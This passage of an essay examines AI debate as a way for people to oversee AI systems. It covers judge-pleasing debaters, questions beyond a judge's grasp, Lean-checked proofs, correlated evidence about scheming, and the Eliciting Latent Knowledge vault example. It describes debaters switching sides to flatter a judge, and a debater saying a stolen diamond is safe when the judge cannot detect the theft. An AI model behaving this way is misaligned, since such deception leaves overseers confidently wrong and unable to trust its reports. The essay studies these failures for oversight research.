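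The same experiment shows that a debater's choice of answer can depend on the judge. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose which side to defend and described a judge who would probably disagree with its opinion. For example, a model that put duty before revenge might be told that the judge was vindictive. The models tended to switch to the side that this judge would like. When the description left out the judge's character, they rarely abandoned their own opinion. The reward in debate also encourages debaters to choose the side the judge would like.

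The actual judge in these debates had instructions to be objective, but it still chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's own opinions may have decided most of the debates, but one side may usually have had the better arguments. Moral dilemmas have no answer key that could show which explanation is right.

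### Which questions the evidence covers

Debate has favoured the truth most clearly where a debater could show the judge decisive evidence, such as a passage in a hidden text or a published study. The mathematics experiments partly fit this pattern, since a critic can point to a real error in a solution, but the weaker judges also believed errors that the critic had made up. On unfamiliar facts about technology, people's accuracy improved when they relied only on what the debaters told them, but they were still wrong in about two cases out of five.

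The results are weakest where both sides have the same evidence but interpret it differently. In the detective stories, judges identified the culprit only about half the time overall, so even a modest rhetorical advantage could decide who won. Many questions people would like to ask an AI system, such as why a company failed or whether a policy reduced crime, are of this kind.

Ruth's question about her career is even harder to test, because nobody has an answer key for it. An experimenter could check whether she gives the same answer after debates with different debaters and speaking orders, or whether she still agrees with it a year later. Neither check would show that her answer is correct, since a judge who firmly believes that 15 is prime could pass both.

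## Questions beyond the judge's understanding

In most of these experiments, the judges could follow what the debaters told them, whether or not they believed it. The questions for which Irving and colleagues designed debate may not allow even that. A question can be out of a judge's reach for at least five reasons:

- The argument is too long to hold in mind, although the judge could check any single step. An example is whether a company's 40,000 invoices add up to the total in its accounts.
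- The argument uses concepts the judge lacks. Someone who has never studied abstract algebra can't say whether the "free functor" from sets to groups is unique.
- The answer comes from expert intuition that nobody can put into words. An experienced nurse may see that a child is seriously ill without knowing what she noticed.
- The evidence consists of many pieces that depend on one another, so the judge has to weigh them together. Ten studies may agree only because they share a doubtful assumption.
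- Nothing in the debate can reveal the fact. Nobody counted the pigeons on a certain roof at noon on a certain day in 1850, so the number is as far out of reach as the unrecorded coin toss.

Length alone is the easiest of these to deal with. The debaters can keep halving the pile of invoices, as they halved the range of numbers in the debate about primes, and after at most 16 steps they are arguing about a single invoice. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a person who can follow only three at a time. The PSPACE theorem still holds for such a judge, as long as no statement grows too long. But they suspect that people who see so little of the debate at once would make more mistakes.

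### An inference in words the judge doesn't know

Irving and colleagues also describe a dispute over a proof of several thousand pages, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that this lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debaters narrow the dispute until it concerns one small inference in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics:

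1. A forgetful functor has the free functor from sets to groups as its left adjoint.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Both debaters accept the first three statements, but Alice says the fourth is false. The judge can compare this with an argument in familiar words. The heir is the eldest child of the monarch, there is only one monarch, and nobody has two eldest children, so there is only one heir. The fourth statement follows in the same way, so Alice loses. She can't reject the second statement instead, because she accepted the earlier statements when she called the fourth the *first* mistake.

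Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could use a step that looks logical but isn't. Mathematics has plenty of such steps. For example, a debater might argue that A is a normal subgroup of C because A is a normal subgroup of B and B is a normal subgroup of C. This inference is invalid, though it resembles the valid inference that a kitchen is part of a building because the kitchen is part of a flat and the flat is part of the building. The honest debater can reply that if Ann is Bea's neighbour and Bea is Carl's, Ann need not be Carl's neighbour. A judge who accepts only inferences that hold whatever the words mean will reject the step, but a judge who relies on the more natural comparison may be fooled.

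When the judge rules for Bob about the free functor, she understands that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not what any of them mean. She accepts the premises only because neither Bob nor Alice disputes them, so she can't notice if both debaters share a mistaken theory.

An audience member raised this possibility after Samuel Bowman's 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Bowman answered that the judge has to verify the evidence and the logic, not merely decide that one side is doing better. He expects a successful case to be "pretty close to a proof" and often very long. This requirement protects a judge who can check the premises, but the judge in the category theory example can't check them.

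### Proofs that a computer has checked

Relying on an argument's form can be very safe if the checker is good enough. For example, the proof assistant Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof in its formal language follows from earlier ones. This requires no understanding of what the proof is about.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof, produced by one of the company's AI systems, that smooth motion can break down in a finite time under the equations that describe how fluids flow. The proof came with a version in Lean. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe that the 166-page manuscript is correct but have so far learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans",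 though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

The month before, OpenAI had released ten other results, each with a Lean certificate, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) reported that the certificates contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

Other machine-written proofs have no such certificate. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research problems and warned that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In October, the company released 722 manuscripts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that it had put many of the proofs into Lean and promised more. For the rest, a reader must rely on experts or something like debate. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups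 of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that researchers have called for independent verification.

These proofs show that people can have very good reasons to believe an answer they don't understand. The judge in the category theory example plays the same role as Lean, but less reliably, because a comparison with kitchens can mislead the judge but not Lean. Somebody still has to understand the question, because if the formal statement defined "smooth" wrongly, Lean would accept a valid proof of a different claim. And most questions, such as whether a company is well run, have no formal version to check.

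### Intuition and correlated evidence

Suppose the question is whether a sick child should go to hospital tonight, and the nurse's hunch is right. A debater who shares that hunch has no chain of steps to offer, so the debate can't narrow to a step that the judge can check. Some expertise is easier to pass on. Bowman mentions a chemistry question in which it matters that a compound is bright yellow. Many papers on the compound might leave that out, but a debater can state it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people routinely reason with concepts they cannot formalise, and that questions involving such concepts are hard to debate.

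The debater could cite the nurse's record instead. If 90 of her last 100 warnings were right, the judge has good reason to believe her without knowing what she saw. This replaces a question about the child with one about the nurse, which the judge can answer. This approach works less well for an AI system's own hunches, because a good record on cases that people could check later doesn't show that the system is right, or honest, about cases they can't check.

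*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this worry to AI systems that do safety research on their successors. Such research may use concepts foreign to people, or rules of thumb that a system has learned from vast amounts of data. If people can't follow an argument, they can't find its mistakes. The paper, which Irving co-wrote, lists debate among the methods that may not be enough.

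The paper gives correlated evidence as a further reason for doubt. In its example, ten research papers each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose the odds start even and each paper alone would double the odds against scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing, the chance of scheming is about 5%, or fifty times higher. The assessment can be badly wrong even if no individual paper contains an error.

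Debate can handle this case if the opponent points out the shared theory. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They would also have debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only if someone overstates it. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine as simply as by addition, but they don't know whether it works in general.

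Other correlations are harder to point out. Suppose someone tosses two coins, then places a third heads up if the first two match and tails up if they don't. Any two of the three coins are independent, but any two together determine the third. A judge who compared research papers two at a time would miss the dependence among three papers related in this way. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another like this, possibly without anyone knowing. They argue that debate breaks a claim down into a deductive argument but has no satisfactory way to combine uncertain, correlated parts. An AI system could select a few key papers to simplify the evidence, but then people would have to trust its selection.

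The ideal verdict still exists. If no debater can get the judge to understand the correlation, she may multiply the odds as though the papers were independent and reach 0.1%, which is then the correct answer on the constitutive reading.

### Rewarding a justified admission of ignorance

Irving and colleagues do not expect debate to answer every question. They want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater shows that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could win every debate by saying that nobody knows. In the vacation example, Alice might claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

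A game whose possible sequences of moves form a tree illustrates the idea. Max wants a high final score, Min wants a low one, and Max moves first. The debate is about whether the score will be at most 4 if Max and Min both play well, but the debaters may show only two moves.

In one tree, Min can end the game with a score of 4 or 2, whatever Max does first. Min doesn't need the tree's longer branches, so Min can prove this within two moves, and Max can't claim ignorance.

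In the other tree, Max can move to a position where Min either ends the game at 10 or lets it continue to a score of 5, which takes a third move. Min won't choose 10, because that would refute the claim immediately, so the game is still going after two moves. The claim is false. Max can't prove this in the moves available, but has shown that two moves aren't enough to settle it.

The same test works for longer games. Alice claims that a game can't be decided within 100 moves, then plays to delay the end while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her claim was wrong. Showing that a long game is possible doesn't prove her claim. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, and although researchers have constructed artificial games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves, the existence of such games doesn't prevent Go players from knowing who is winning.

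In these games, the judge only has to see whether the game is over. Most questions have no comparable sign that the debate has settled them. The judge has to decide whether Alaska's scenery offsets Bali's beaches, or whether a longer debate would make an unfamiliar argument clear, and a debater can mislead her about either. Under the definition of the ideal verdict, "this debate can't settle it" is just another answer she weighs against the others.

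For example, suppose the judge can't understand the reasons for the true answer, so she prefers it to a false one only 45% of the time. If she prefers an admission of ignorance to either answer 60% of the time, the ideal verdict is that the debate can't settle the question. If she finds such admissions feeble and prefers them only 40% of the time, the ideal verdict is the false answer, even though the question is just as far beyond her as in the first case.

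A judge who accepts admissions of ignorance too readily makes debate useless, and developers would notice. But Irving and colleagues say that developers might never discover the opposite mistake, where a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent couldn't persuade the judge of that.

### What the system knows and what the judge would conclude

A system may also hold information that never reaches the judge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People can see inside only through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some of these plans let a thief take the diamond but leave the camera showing one. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent the theft,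 and the problem is how to train it to report the theft.

A trained system might answer questions in two ways. A direct translator puts what the system has worked out into human terms, and so gives the answer a person should believe. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the pictures and the plan. A table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows that the two give the same answer until the camera stops showing what is really there. Training on cases that people can check therefore doesn't favour either one. If people sometimes mislabel those cases, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

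Debate falls between the two. Suppose the question is whether the diamond is still on its stand, and the camera shows a diamond in all three of these cases.

| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | Ideal verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is still there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and hung a photograph in front of the camera, with one edge just visible | No | Yes | No |
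| A thief took it and altered the picture by a physical effect that no person understands | No | Yes | Yes |

A person watching alone would miss the edge of the photograph, but a debater can win by pointing to it. When the thief uses the unknown effect, the honest debater has no evidence the judge could follow. The ideal verdict therefore rewards the answer the judge would reach after both sides have shown her everything they can. That answer is often much better than the one she would reach alone, but it isn't the same as what the system knows. In the case of the unknown effect, a debater trying to win will say the diamond is there, even if it has the information that the diamond is gone.

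The honest debater could argue that nobody can tell whether the camera is working, but a dishonest one could make the same argument whenever the diamond is safe. If the judge always accepts it, the camera is useless, and if she never does, the thief succeeds. She faces much the same problem with obfuscated arguments.

Christiano and colleagues think debate might not teach people enough to close the gap, even if debate and similar methods produce honest assistants that help people learn as much as they can. Scientists improve their picture of the world by steps they understand, while training adjusts a network in whatever way improves its predictions, and either process might need less computation to reach a given piece of knowledge. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation than training a system that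 could explain why a protein folds as it does. A remaining gap would count as a failure by their standard because they want a method that needs only slightly more computation than ordinary training.

### Teaching the judge

If the judge lacks a concept, someone can try to teach it to her. Irving and colleagues list this, along with practice, among the possible remedies for poor judging. In Bowman's plan, judges would train extensively in fields where someone can tell them whether they were right, then judge debates in harder, less familiar fields. He calls it a big open question whether the training would carry over. He also asks whether people have blind spots that remain no matter how often someone points out the mistake. He suspects that a careful judge would eventually learn to avoid any fallacy, and says that if he is wrong, science and democracy are probably in trouble too.

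On the evidential reading, teaching the judge is clearly an improvement, as long as it works. If the judge of the free functor question spends a year studying category theory, she can check the premises she previously took on trust. Her teachers can test her on theorems mathematicians have already proved.

On the constitutive reading, the course replaces the judge with a different one. The ideal verdict depends on how a particular person would react to each possible exchange, and the course has changed how she reacts. If her ideal verdict was no before the course and yes after it, neither verdict is a mistake under the definition. Anyone who prefers the second has to say that the trained judge is better at finding the truth, which means the truth can't just be whatever a judge would endorse.

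Who does the teaching matters even more for Ruth's decision about the charity. A month with a development economist might lead her to one verdict, and a month with a hospital chaplain to another, and there are no proven theorems to test the two courses against. If "correct" means what Ruth would endorse after the right education, debate becomes another theory of an ideal adviser and loses its main advantage, which is that the person who decides is still Ruth.

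The debaters could instead teach Ruth themselves. An opponent can then object to a slanted lesson, and Ruth is the same person when the debate begins. But a debate that includes a year of lessons is a very different game from one with a few short statements, so this also changes the definition, by changing the protocol rather than the judge.

Teaching could even take away the concepts used to ask the question. Christiano and colleagues consider that the best model of the vault might not include familiar objects such as diamonds or robbers. A person who adopted that model might predict every picture perfectly but no longer be able to tell from it whether the diamond is on its stand. The researchers hope that people who could examine such a model would recognise how its parts correspond to ordinary things, and that the right correspondence would "click into place". They also want a way to tell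 whether a correspondence is correct, but they don't yet have one.

### No verdict, an arbitrary verdict or a false one

When a question is too hard for the judge, the least harmful result is no verdict. Bowman's version of debate allows for this because a debater's reward depends on how confident the judge is. The judge may stay at 50–50 if neither side has given her fully satisfactory reasons, even if one side argued better. Bowman is content for many debates to end this way if the others end in the right answer. A verdict that keeps reversing as the debate gets longer can also be a sign that there is no usable verdict.

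In the original game, the judge has to pick a winner even when she can't tell who is right, so her verdict may look like an answer but reflect something irrelevant. If two debaters argue about whether there were more than ten pigeons on the roof in 1850, for example, she may choose whoever spoke last. Repeating the debate with other judges and speaking orders would often expose this, because the verdicts would differ. But if every judge leaned slightly the same way, the verdicts could still agree, even if each judge were only 51% sure. Developers therefore need to record judges' confidence as well as their verdicts.

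A confidently wrong verdict is the most dangerous kind, because nothing about the debate suggests a problem. The judge who trusts the vault's camera and the person who multiplies the odds from ten correlated papers are both sure. Bowkis and colleagues similarly distinguish failing to find a way to make a system safe from wrongly believing that one has found it. People who know they have failed can wait. Irving and colleagues write that honest ignorance is fine, while "successful lies could be disastrous."

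Admitting ignorance and staying at 50–50 both depend on the judge noticing that she doesn't understand the question. Noticing this kind of limit is hard even with easier material. In an experiment Bowman describes, human debaters argued over questions about stories the judges hadn't read. After months of practice, the judges were right about 84% of the time, but were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions. They would have had no trouble understanding the stories, whereas a judge who lacks the relevant concepts has fewer ways to notice that she doesn't understand.

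The definition of the ideal verdict doesn't separate these outcomes, because it accepts any answer with at least an even chance of winning. Requiring an answer to win with high confidence would turn many arbitrary verdicts into no verdict, but confidently wrong verdicts would still pass.

### Relying on answers that nobody can explain

Irving and colleagues defend these limits. A system trained without debate may be able to answer more questions, but a system whose answers no one can explain is less trustworthy and could be dangerous, so people may not want those answers. They argue that waiting for systems that can explain their answers would still bring most of the benefits, if the delay is acceptable. Bowman likewise cares more about trusting the answers he gets than about answering every question. He says "we're stuck" when the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for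 any human judge.

If people rejected every answer that came without an explanation they could understand, they would give up many true and useful ones. The parents who ignore the nurse because she can't explain her judgment keep a seriously ill child at home. Doctors have often prescribed drugs that worked in trials long before anyone knew how they worked, and a biologist can test a predicted protein shape in the laboratory without an explanation of the prediction. It seems more reasonable to reject unexplained answers only when nobody can test them safely in another way.

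The safety of a very capable AI system is such a question. Bowkis and colleagues point out that one can't find out whether such a system is dangerous by releasing it and seeing what happens. The defence is therefore strongest here, but the loss is also greatest if the only sound argument that a system is safe is one that people can't follow. Waiting may not be possible either. Irving and colleagues concede that if debate makes systems weaker, developers are less likely to use it, and the delay is worth much less if a competitor releases the system anyway.

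The defence also concerns only which answers people should rely on. If the child was seriously ill, "take her to hospital" was the right answer that night, even though the nurse couldn't say why and no debater could have convinced the parents.
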